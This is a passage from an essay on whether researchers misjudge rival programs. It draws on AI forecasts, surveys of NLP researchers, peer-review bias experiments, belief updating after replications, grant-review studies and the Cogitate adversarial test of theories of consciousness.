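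That core has some support. In Seoul LeCun pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. He had made nearly the same comparison in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* (2022), and it has held up better than his remark about the table. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero released on 29 October, in which they argue that a small model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Even if they are right, this does little to support the forecast until somebody uses that better picture to build a machine that can do more.

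### Forecasts that nobody can score

The table omits many of the best-known statements in this dispute because they cannot be checked. In 2022 LeCun said that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, but there is no agreed test of a cat's common sense. Marcus wrote the same year that deep learning was "hitting a wall", without specifying how little progress would confirm the claim. Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes the forecast compatible with any outcome, and he did not specify how large a change would be material. Chollet estimated in 2024 that OpenAI had delayed general intelligence by five to ten years, but nobody can observe how the field would have developed without OpenAI's influence.

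A forecast's score can depend on how a vague word is defined, and the forecaster's friends and critics will each pick the definition they like. Suppose a doubter said in May 2024 that language models had a 5% chance of learning to "reason" within two years. If "reason" means solving new Olympiad problems, the event happened and the Brier score is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, which is very poor. If it means planning how to tidy an unfamiliar house and then doing it with a robot, the event did not happen and the score is 0.05² = 0.0025.

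Careful wording helps settle disputes over forecasts, but not all of them. In 2022 Alexander bet one of his readers that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak. He declared victory within three months, but the Google model he used would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 a newer model drew the scenes as written, and his opponent agreed that he had won.

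### What other researchers thought

The people in the table are famous partly because they hold strong opinions. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed a wider group in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Of the 480 people who completed it, the team analysed the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5% of all the researchers who met that criterion.

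Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree. One statement was that scaled-up versions of established techniques, using the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% agreed, but the average guess was 47%, the largest gap in the survey. Respondents also underestimated support for older ideas. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts.

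A researcher who adjusted a forecast towards "what the field thinks" in 2022 would therefore have moved it towards a consensus that did not exist. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect most researchers' views, though their sample overrepresented Americans and Twitter users.

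These answers are hard to score as forecasts. Even an enthusiast could reasonably reject the scaling statement, because "any important problem" is a very high standard. Anyone who believes the statement about linguistic structure can keep believing it as long as one important problem remains unsolved. Language models have done far more without such structure than most of its defenders expected, but no result before 2100 could strictly prove those defenders wrong.

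The second survey accompanied AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research. Of its 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. According to the report, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, was narrower than this finding, because "current AI approaches" covers much more than language models, including reinforcement learning. A respondent who expected today's systems, which combine the two, to reach AGI could therefore have been unsure how to answer.

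The 76% may also represent fewer people than it appears to. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, while just over 55% chose reasoning. If a third answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 120 people. Those people probably cared more about the subject than the other respondents did, and AAAI has long included many symbolic AI researchers. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is unclear how to measure that share in a neural network that writes a program and then runs it.

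Respondents could also choose to answer questions on hype, the subject of a chapter by the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Of those who did, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matched reality. A majority also wanted a public repository of predictions about AI, with regular checks on their accuracy. The chapter reports this majority as 59%, but its figures for "agree" and "strongly agree" add up to 69%.

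## How scientists judge findings and proposals from other camps

Public predictions and surveys can't show why a researcher doubts a rival program, because doubters and believers have usually seen different evidence. An experimenter can remove that difference by giving two groups of scientists versions of a paper that describe the same methods but report opposite results. If the groups rate the methods differently, the results must have influenced their ratings.

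### One paper, two results

In the 1970s, behaviourist psychologists taught children by rewarding good work. Critics argued that a child who gets prizes for solving puzzles loses interest in puzzles once the prizes stop, and almost all behaviourists denied it. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) wrote a fake paper on this question and sent it to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which energetically promoted behaviourist methods. Sixty-seven returned reviews.

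Every referee read the same introduction and methods. In one version of the paper, children who had received prizes did better than the others after the prizes stopped. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the curves, so these children did worse. A third version had no results. All the versions also contained an accidental mistake, an impossible division of eight children into groups of three. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

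| | Results favoured rewards | Results counted against rewards | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Quality of the methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed the mistake | 3 of 12 | 10 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Referees who saw no results were about as favourable as those who saw welcome ones, and not much more likely to notice the mistake. This suggests that the referees read as usual until a result bothered them, then looked for problems.

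The gap in the methods ratings is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. But it comes from only 26 people, and the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 3.5 points. The referees' agreement with one another about the methods was only 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although they had expected 0.69. Mahoney also inferred the referees' beliefs about rewards from the journal they reviewed for, rather than asking them.

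Some referees may prefer papers that find something. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a paper that reported either a positive finding or no difference. The reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated its methods lower. Discover reports that a later field experiment on peer review found smaller effects than most of the few earlier ones. This preference can't explain Mahoney's result, however, because both versions of his paper reported a clear effect of rewards.

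### When it is rational to doubt an unwelcome result

The psychologist Jonathan Koehler ran a similar experiment in 1993 on scientists whose views he knew. According to a blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Each respondent judged an invented study of telepathy, with good or bad methods and positive or negative results. Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with their views. This tendency was slightly stronger among the sceptics, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In their written comments, the sceptics criticised the well-designed study less than the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally.

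Koehler pointed out that this behaviour can be rational. A reader never sees everything that happened in a laboratory, and a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a hidden flaw. Suppose a sceptic gives telepathy a 5% chance of being real and thinks that 70% of studies like this one are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 95% of the time, and a flawed one is equally likely to report telepathy or not. The probability that a sound study reports telepathy is then

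0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095,

compared with 0.5 for a flawed study. If the study does report telepathy, the probability that it is sound falls from 70% to

(0.7 × 0.095) / (0.7 × 0.095 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.31.

If the same study reports no telepathy, the probability that it is sound rises to 81%. A parapsychologist who gives telepathy a 95% chance should reach exactly the opposite ratings, and both are reasoning correctly from their initial beliefs.

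This defence doesn't allow the sceptic to ignore the study. Under the same assumptions, the sceptic's belief in telepathy should rise from 5% to about 19%, even after allowing for the chance that the study is flawed. A sceptic who first lowers their trust in the study to 31% because of its result, and then uses that 31% to decide how far to update their belief in telepathy, will mistakenly stop at about 8% because they have counted the surprising result twice.

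The defence also doesn't cover flaws that anyone can see. Eight children can't be divided into groups of three, whatever the results were. A surprising result is a good reason to read a single paper more carefully. But if referees check only unwelcome papers, they let through the mistakes in welcome ones, and the published evidence for their own program looks stronger than it is. Someone who later forecasts from that evidence may be too optimistic about the program even if they aren't biased.

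Scientists also doubt surprising results from their own laboratories. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed recordings of 12 meetings at three leading molecular biology laboratories. The scientists had not predicted 223 of the 417 results discussed. They blamed the method for 196 of these and considered changing the theory for only 27. In interviews, they said that experiments often go wrong for technical reasons. They followed up most of the surprises, and 84 appeared again. They then offered theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84, or 61%, compared with 12% the first time. These scientists tested their doubts with more experiments and often dropped them when the results recurred, whereas a referee who rejects a rival's paper doesn't usually repeat the experiment.

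*How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* reports a survey in which 623 biologists interpreted ambiguous scatterplots. Changing only the labels, so that a relationship seemed more or less likely in advance, changed how strong a relationship the biologists saw. This effect was weaker among the most experienced biologists, the opposite of what we would expect if long careers made people cling to their expectations.

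None of these experiments separates what scientists expect from what they want. *Of preferences and priors* did so for political partisans by comparing how people rated a study's quality before and after learning its results, using different people for each condition. Across four experiments with 4,010 participants, people's preferences biased their judgments even after the researchers accounted for prior beliefs. Koehler's defence covers only the influence of prior beliefs. Scientists may differ from partisans, but the same method would work on them.

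### Changing one's mind after a replication

A scientist who rates a paper harshly may still learn from it, so it is better to measure beliefs before and after new evidence. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, did this with 1,096 psychologists. Many laboratories were about to repeat some published experiments. One of these had found that Americans imagine rich people living further north in a city than poor people. Each psychologist read summaries of three of the original experiments, then estimated the size of each effect and the chance that it was larger than 0.1 standard deviations, the cutoff for a trivial effect. A year or more later, they read the replication results and answered again.

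McDiarmid compared their answers with those of a Bayesian model. Suppose a psychologist's best guess is that an effect is 0.25, with an 85% chance that it exceeds 0.1. A large replication then finds 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The model averages the two estimates, weighting each by its precision, so the replication counts about eight times as much as the guess. The chance that the effect exceeds 0.1 falls from 85% to 27%.

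| Average confidence that the effect is more than trivial | Before | After | What the model advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the evidence should have lowered it | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| When the evidence should have raised it | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough. They made about 60% of the recommended change when the evidence went against a finding and about 40% when it supported one. People trying to protect published findings would have responded more to the supporting evidence. The psychologists also changed their minds at least as much as they had predicted they would, and there was little sign that those who believed in an effect became more critical of a replication's methods after it failed.

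Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because the model assumes that a replication tests exactly the same effect as the original, and psychologists often suspect that some difference in setting matters. But even those who gave the replication the best possible ratings ended at 17%, compared with the model's 4%. Some may have used rough rules instead of calculating. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) found in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* that researchers' belief in a theory rose with the number of statistically significant results. They also examined the shortcuts researchers used to combine studies. A shortcut like counting successes could make researchers on either side respond too little to one very large study.

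McDiarmid also asked the psychologists how invested they were in each finding, meaning how much they wanted it to be supported or refuted. Those who wanted it supported lowered their confidence more after unfavorable results, mainly because they had started higher. Among people who began equally confident, final confidence was only about two percentage points higher for each additional point on the five-point investment scale. But this investment was mild, because the psychologists were judging experiments drawn from a common pool, and few had probably built careers on them. The result doesn't rule out a larger effect for someone with fifteen years in a research program.

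Psychologists who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias updated their beliefs no better than the rest. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility updated slightly more.

Scientists who collect the data themselves have more at stake. *How do scientists update their beliefs?* (Protzko and Simons, 2019), a conference abstract, describes a study of scientists in six replication projects, each with many laboratories. The scientists reported how strongly they believed in the original effect before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and after seeing everyone's. If twenty laboratories collect equal amounts of data, each scientist's own data should get one-twentieth of the weight given to the new evidence. A scientist whose belief changes a lot after seeing their own results and hardly at all after seeing the other nineteen sets is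 giving their own data far too much weight. The abstract reports no results, so it doesn't show whether scientists make this mistake.

Stated beliefs can also change faster than a field does. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) found that even replications that strongly contradicted a well-known result did not necessarily change how other researchers cited it. A psychologist's private confidence in a result may drop from 63% to 28%, and they may still cite the original paper in their next article, perhaps because the article's argument depends on it.

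### Grant reviewers who know the field

Reviewing a grant proposal involves forecasting, because the research hasn't happened yet. The score is a less exact forecast than a probability because it also reflects how valuable success would be, but it directly affects rival programs.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends grant applications to committees of working scientists. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that these reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. The two effects can be measured separately because they change funding decisions in different ways. For example, a committee with no reviewers from an applicant's area might fund 20% of strong applications and 10% of weak ones. Adding a reviewer who is biased in favor of that area, but no better informed, would raise both rates. Adding one who is better informed,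 but unbiased, would raise the rate for strong applications and lower it for weak ones.

| | Strong applications funded | Weak applications funded |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer from the area | 20% | 10% |
| Reviewer adds only expertise | 25% | 5% |
| Reviewer adds only bias | 23% | 13% |
| Reviewer adds both | 28% | 8% |

Expertise widens the gap in success rates between strong and weak applications, because a better-informed reviewer can tell them apart. Bias raises both success rates by the same amount. With enough applications of known quality, an economist can estimate both effects from the funding decisions alone.

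To measure the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones, Li counted citations to papers that the applicants published on the same topic soon after the review. This works because NIH applicants often have the research nearly finished when they apply. As she explains in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*, they tend to publish it even if they don't get the grant.

Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so comparing related applicants with unrelated ones would not have separated favouritism from merit. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than the temporary reviewers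 who join for a meeting. If permanent and temporary reviewers cite equally good applicants, any extra success for applicants cited by more permanent members comes from those members' influence.

The draft of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) covers almost 100,000 applications for funding. Each additional permanent committee member who worked in an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as if the application's quality had improved by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees with at least one such member also followed quality over 50% more closely. If the committees had treated these applicants like those from other areas, the research they funded would have been 2% to 3% worse, measured by later publications and citations. The published paper concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

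Citations may make expert reviewers look more accurate than they are, however, because the scientists who cite a paper mostly work in the same area as its author and may share the reviewer's high opinion of that area. If a whole community overrates its own program, its members will fund one another's proposals and then cite the results, and Li's method will count some of that shared error as expertise. Her comparison is better at detecting a reviewer who favours weak work within an area than at detecting an area that is weak as a whole.

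### Reviewers who don't know the applicant

An experiment at an American medical school, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), seems to contradict Li's finding. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped the school run a real competition for research ideas about an endocrine disease. They recruited 142 of its researchers as evaluators, some from outside the field, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who the applicants or other evaluators were, and applicants did not know who was evaluating them.

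Each proposal went to about 14 people, some close to its subject and some far from it. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare different people's scores for the same proposal without having to know how good it was. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and the closest evaluators scored them 1.1 points out of 10 lower than the most distant did. If only the closest evaluators had decided, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking.

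Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations. If distant evaluators were simply less accurate, their scores would have been more scattered but no higher on average. Self-interest could raise or lower scores, since a reviewer might promote their own area or block a competitor in it, but other patterns in the scores did not fit that explanation. The researchers concluded that experts see more of a proposal's problems. An evaluator who spots five flaws in a familiar kind of proposal and one in an unfamiliar kind should assume that the second has flaws they missed, and the scores suggest that evaluators don't allow for this enough.

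People who know little about a rival program might therefore be too generous to it, at least when judging a written proposal. But Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators rewarded a little novelty and marked down highly novel proposals by a similar amount. If a rival program's proposal is both unfamiliar to the reviewer and highly novel, the unfamiliarity would tend to raise its score and the novelty would tend to lower it. Very novel proposals may also deserve lower scores because they fail more often, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule this out.

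### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The most obvious difference is that NIH reviewers know whose application they are reading. Suppose that knowing a subject well makes a reviewer notice flaws in a proposal that lower its score by one point, and that knowing and respecting the applicant's work raises the score by two. An expert would then score the proposal one point higher than a reviewer who knew neither the subject nor the applicant's work, but one point lower if the name were removed. Both studies could therefore be right about how expertise affects reviewers.

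The two studies also defined closeness differently. Li's related reviewers had cited the applicant, so they had usually found that person's work useful. Boudreau and colleagues measured how far a proposal overlapped with an evaluator's expertise, so a competitor or critic could count as being as close as an ally. NIH committees discuss most of the stronger applications before voting, which lets a permanent member argue for a colleague's work, whereas the medical school's evaluators scored brief proposals without discussing them. An NIH applicant may also already have most of the results, while the medical school asked only for ideas. Researchers could test how much applicants' names matter by giving two groups of reviewers the same proposals and hiding the names from one group.

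Neither study recorded which research program anyone belonged to. Scientists who study the same disease may belong to rival programs, and those who share a method may work on different diseases. A measure based on subject matter would have put Minsky very close to Rosenblatt, his opponent in the dispute between symbolic AI and neural networks. Li's results fit own-program optimism if the people a reviewer cites are mostly from the reviewer's own program. They show rival pessimism only in the sense that money given to one applicant is unavailable to others. The medical school's results don't fit either error very well, because evaluators judged the work they knew best most harshly.

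The two studies also cover only people who applied. Li told the American Economic Association that a clubby field may discourage students who belong to a minority or study at a rural institution. It may also discourage researchers with rival methods, like the outsiders who moved into biomedical subfields only after a star scientist died. If researchers from a rival program never apply, a committee will have no record of misjudging their proposals.

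## When rival schools predict the same experiment

Researchers can favour their own program when they decide how to test it, before referees or grant reviewers judge the work. Each camp usually designs and runs the tests of its own theory, so two rival theories can both build up a good record without ever being tested in the same experiment.

### Each camp tests its own theory

The neuroscience of consciousness is an extreme case, with "almost no dialogue" between its four main theories, according to Cleeremans in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*. The evidence comes from ConTraSt, a database published by Yaron and colleagues in 2022 that covers 412 experiments. Only 15% challenged a theory, and only 7% tested predictions from more than one.

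Yaron and colleagues trained a program to guess which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone. The program was right 80% of the time. Guesses based only on how often each theory gets support would have been right 68% of the time, so knowing the methods removed about 40% of the errors. The best clue was whether an experiment compared states of consciousness, such as waking and deep sleep, or particular contents, such as seeing a face and missing it.

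This isn't necessarily bias, because a theory about what makes a brain conscious at all naturally leads its supporters to study sleep and anaesthesia. When Yaron and colleagues looked at the two kinds of experiment separately, they could predict little or nothing from the methods about which theory the results would support. It is harder to excuse another of their findings, that researchers who set out to test a theory's predictions challenged it more often than researchers who brought the theory in afterwards to interpret their results.

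Psychotherapy researchers have argued about this problem for decades, because the person who runs a trial of two therapies often prefers one of them. In 1999, Lester Luborsky and colleagues compared researchers' preferences, which the field calls allegiance, with the results of 29 such studies and found a correlation of about 0.85. In 2013, Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 earlier meta-analyses and found a correlation of about 0.26. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in results associated with allegiance, which was about 72% in the 1999 analysis and about 7% in the 2013 one.

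Even the smaller correlation doesn't show that allegiance changes results. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier trials found it to be better. The review also describes another analysis by Munder's group, which covered 79 comparisons in trials for depression and post-traumatic stress and found a closer link between allegiance and outcome in badly designed trials. If researchers were only following good evidence, I would expect the link to be at least as close in the well-designed trials, since those measure a therapy's real effect better.

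This can happen without anyone cheating. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists poor training of therapists and unpublished negative findings among the possible causes. A rival therapy may also get a weak trial because the people running the trial don't practise that therapy. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* found that many trials of humanistic therapy, which relies more on a supportive relationship than on set techniques, came from researchers who favoured another therapy. Many also used a version that humanistic therapists would not consider a genuine treatment. One remedy is to have supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

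### Two theories of consciousness and one set of data

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a more general remedy, adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together and write down their predictions before running it. The largest example so far is Cogitate, which tested two theories of consciousness.

Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory. They hold that people become conscious of something when a brain network broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is essential to that network. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. Its supporters expect the relevant network to be mainly at the back of the brain.

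Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023), before anyone announced results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for occasional targets. Some lay in a brain scanner, some sat under sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic field, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Both camps approved the design, but neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

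| Question | Workspace camp's prediction | IIT camp's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex, even for details that don't matter to the task | Best at the back, and prefrontal signals will add nothing | The back revealed both the kind of picture and which way a face pointed; the prefrontal cortex revealed the kind, but not reliably the direction; it added nothing |
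| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | A prefrontal burst at the start only; lasting activity at a few sites at the back |
| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise faces and objects, briefly | Early visual areas and those recognition areas, throughout | Neither, on the measure agreed in advance; a measure that the team added later found the brief prefrontal link |

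The workspace theory's most serious failure was the missing second burst. Activity rose at 123 of the 655 prefrontal electrodes when a picture appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found pairs of bursts at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect them. The most direct challenge to IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony.

Each camp published its own interpretation alongside the results. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Tononi wrote that the findings supported IIT's overall claim. They thought the synchrony prediction had failed quite possibly because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. Dehaene wrote that the first burst confirmed his theory. He suggested that participants had started thinking about something else before the picture disappeared, in which case there was no second change in consciousness to detect. He also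 objected that any physiologist would have predicted the lasting activity at the back of the brain, with or without IIT.

The IIT camp's excuse seems the better one. Surgeons place electrodes where the patient needs them, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that few covered the early visual areas, although the magnetic recordings from healthy volunteers showed no lasting synchrony either. Dehaene blames the task, which he had approved. He could still be right, and an experimenter could test his suggestion by asking participants how long they kept each picture in mind, or by having the object slide behind a screen to make its disappearance more interesting.

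As with the sceptic reading a telepathy study, a good excuse justifies a smaller change of mind, but not none. Suppose a supporter thinks IIT has an 80% chance of being right, and that if it is right, there is an 80% chance that lasting synchrony exists. If IIT is wrong, they expect the test to find no synchrony 95% of the time. After a negative result from a test that never misses real synchrony, the chance that IIT is right should be

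(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.46.

If the test would miss real synchrony half the time, the probability of a negative result under IIT rises from 0.2 to 0.6. So after a negative result, even a supporter who thinks the electrodes were badly placed should lower their confidence in IIT from 80% to 72%.

The written predictions also make later changes easy to spot. The workspace camp had predicted a burst between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared. A later preprint defending the theory, *GNW theoretical framework*, counts the burst as a success "in the predicted time-window (200-800ms)", which is three times as wide. The camp had little need for the wider window, because the prefrontal signal that distinguished faces from objects lasted from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, which overlaps the original one. According to the preprint, the study also could not test the theory's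 most central predictions, because it never compared conscious with unconscious processing. In a February 2026 lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) still presented the burst, which he calls ignition, as a key prediction.

Outside critics were harsher, though some of them had theories of their own. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, who pioneered a rival theory, reviewed the paper negatively for *Nature* and then helped write an open letter, with 124 signatories, that called IIT pseudoscience. Another critic, Joel Snyder, said that other theories could have generated the same predictions. This objection is fair for the predictions that succeeded, because a result that every camp expects isn't evidence for one theory over another, but it is weaker for the predictions that failed.

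Neither camp published probabilities for its predictions, unlike the participants in a joint project on AI risk, so it is hard to tell whether the failures reflect optimism about their own programs. A camp that gave each of three independent predictions an 80% chance of success should expect a 49% chance of at least one failure, so IIT's one failure out of three is unremarkable. All three of the workspace camp's predictions failed at least in part, which looks more like overconfidence, but they all depended on the prefrontal cortex and so could easily fail together.

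Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe another test of the same two theories in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The experiments use monkeys and mice, in which researchers can place electrodes where they are needed to test the theories.

### Who changed their minds

Three laboratories with different theories of working memory collaborated for several years. Working memory is the small amount of information people keep in mind while doing something else. Robert Logie's group thinks that storing information and processing it depend largely on separate systems. If so, doing arithmetic should barely disturb a person's memory for a list of letters. Nelson Cowan's group, and another led by Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos, think that both activities draw on the same limited attention, so each should interfere with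 the other. *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports four of the joint experiments.

In *How Do Scientific Views Change*, Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020) look back on the project and conclude that such a collaboration will not usually persuade senior researchers to adopt an opponent's theory. But they think it pushes the theories closer together, because everyone has to explain the same growing body of results.

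The camps' views may have been close to begin with. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* argues that most theories of working memory share core features and differ largely in detail and emphasis. Logie's lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* suggests that experiments also seldom produce a winner because people do the same task in different ways. In one study of 252 volunteers, 43% did not reliably show all the standard effects of remembering words by silently repeating them. Many had used mental images or meanings instead. Two rival theories could each describe some of the volunteers correctly, and an average over everyone would not show it.

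*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often adversaries change their minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and 29 replied, including three who had been neutral arbiters. About ten reported a change in beliefs, seven reported none, and twelve said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed enough.

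That pattern looks like motivated reasoning, since it is odd for 29 people to include winners but no losers. However, people whose theories did badly may not have answered, and many projects had no clear winner. One arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not justified it. Respondents were also recalling their beliefs afterwards, whereas the psychologists in McDiarmid's replication study stated theirs before and after the evidence arrived. Someone whose confidence in a theory fell from 90% to 70% might honestly report that they had changed their mind or that they had not.

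People outside the rival schools may be the most likely to change their minds. Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher who was impressed by Cogitate, told The New York Times that changing outsiders' minds is the best one can hope for from a successful adversarial collaboration.

### 208 academics forecast an experiment on effort

Cogitate tested only three predictions from each camp, too few to show whether one kind of scientist forecasts better than another. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) collected more than 3,000 forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope paid online participants to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied the incentive. Some participants earned a fixed amount for each set of points, some had to wait for their money, and some only heard how well other people had done. The economists showed 208 academics the results for three conditions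 and asked them to forecast the scores in 15 others.

The academics included psychologists, standard economists, and behavioural economists, who borrow from psychology. If training biased their forecasts, psychologists might have overestimated the effect of praise and comparison, and standard economists the effect of money. The companion paper, *What Motivates Effort*, reports that the three groups made similar forecasts. Psychological motivators worked, though less well than money, and on average the academics had expected them to work.

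Some of their mistakes were also shared across disciplines. A sizeable share of the academics expected people to work less for very low pay than for no pay, because they thought a trivial reward would spoil people's willingness to help. In this experiment, very low pay did not reduce effort. Their reasoning resembles the criticism of rewards in Mahoney's fake paper, which so annoyed behaviourist referees.

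Neither academic rank, citations, nor experience with this kind of experiment predicted accuracy. Forecasters who put in more effort, were more confident, or had done better on other forecasts were somewhat more accurate. The academics made smaller errors than students and other non-experts, but were no better at putting the conditions in the right order. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reused these forecasts, along with others, and reached the conclusion in its title.

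The average of the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, which suggests that the forecasts didn't have much error in common. Suppose the true score is 2,000 points and four people forecast 1,700, 1,900, 2,100 and 2,400. Their average is 2,025, which is closer than any single forecast. If a shared belief raised all four forecasts by 200, the average would be 2,225, and two of the four forecasts would be closer than the average.

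These results are reassuring about the effect of discipline on forecasts, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of commitment to a research program. A psychologist can be loyal to psychology without having a career that depends on whether praise makes people press keys faster. The consciousness researchers had far more to lose, but they made too few predictions to score. A stronger test would be to ask a few hundred members of two rival programs to assign probabilities to the results of the same fifty experiments.

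### From an experiment to the future of a program

Without Cogitate's protocol, few people would remember that workspace theorists had expected a second burst of activity. A historian would probably have found only a paper presenting the first burst as a success. Fixed predictions also meant that everyone answered the same question at the same time, which never happened with the public forecasts about neural networks.

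But a researcher who knows a rival theory well enough to predict its experimental results could still be badly wrong about the program's future. Minsky knew which figures a single-layer perceptron would fail to classify, yet he misjudged what networks with more layers would achieve. An experiment mostly tests what a theory implies today, while a program's future also depends on what its members will invent, how many people join them and who funds them.

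In 1998, Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Both men later took part in Cogitate, and Koch conceded the bet in June 2023 at the conference where the team first presented its results. Nautilus describes those results as supporting his concession. Koch and his allies were right about two of their three predictions for the experiment, but he had been too optimistic about how much researchers would achieve in 25 years.

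## Scored forecasts of technology and politics

Political experts make predictions constantly, unlike the rival camps in Cogitate, and from the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock persuaded hundreds of them to attach probabilities to their predictions. He had noticed that almost no liberals or conservatives had expected a reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev to lead the Soviet Union, yet both sides soon explained how his rise fitted what they already believed. The Long Now Foundation (2007) quotes Tetlock's conclusion that partisans of every kind are vulnerable to "occasional bouts of ideologically induced insanity".

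### Twenty years of political forecasts

Tetlock's 284 experts worked in politics, universities, business and journalism, and answered questions inside and outside their own fields. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports that he had analysed more than 82,000 predictions by 2003, whereas the Long Now Foundation counts 28,000 forecasts. The figures probably describe the same data. The journalist Jonah Lehrer notes in an interview with Tetlock that most questions had three possible answers, and three probabilities for each of 28,000 forecasts would make about 84,000.

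Tetlock looked separately at two things that affect a Brier score:

Brier score = variability + calibration error − discrimination.

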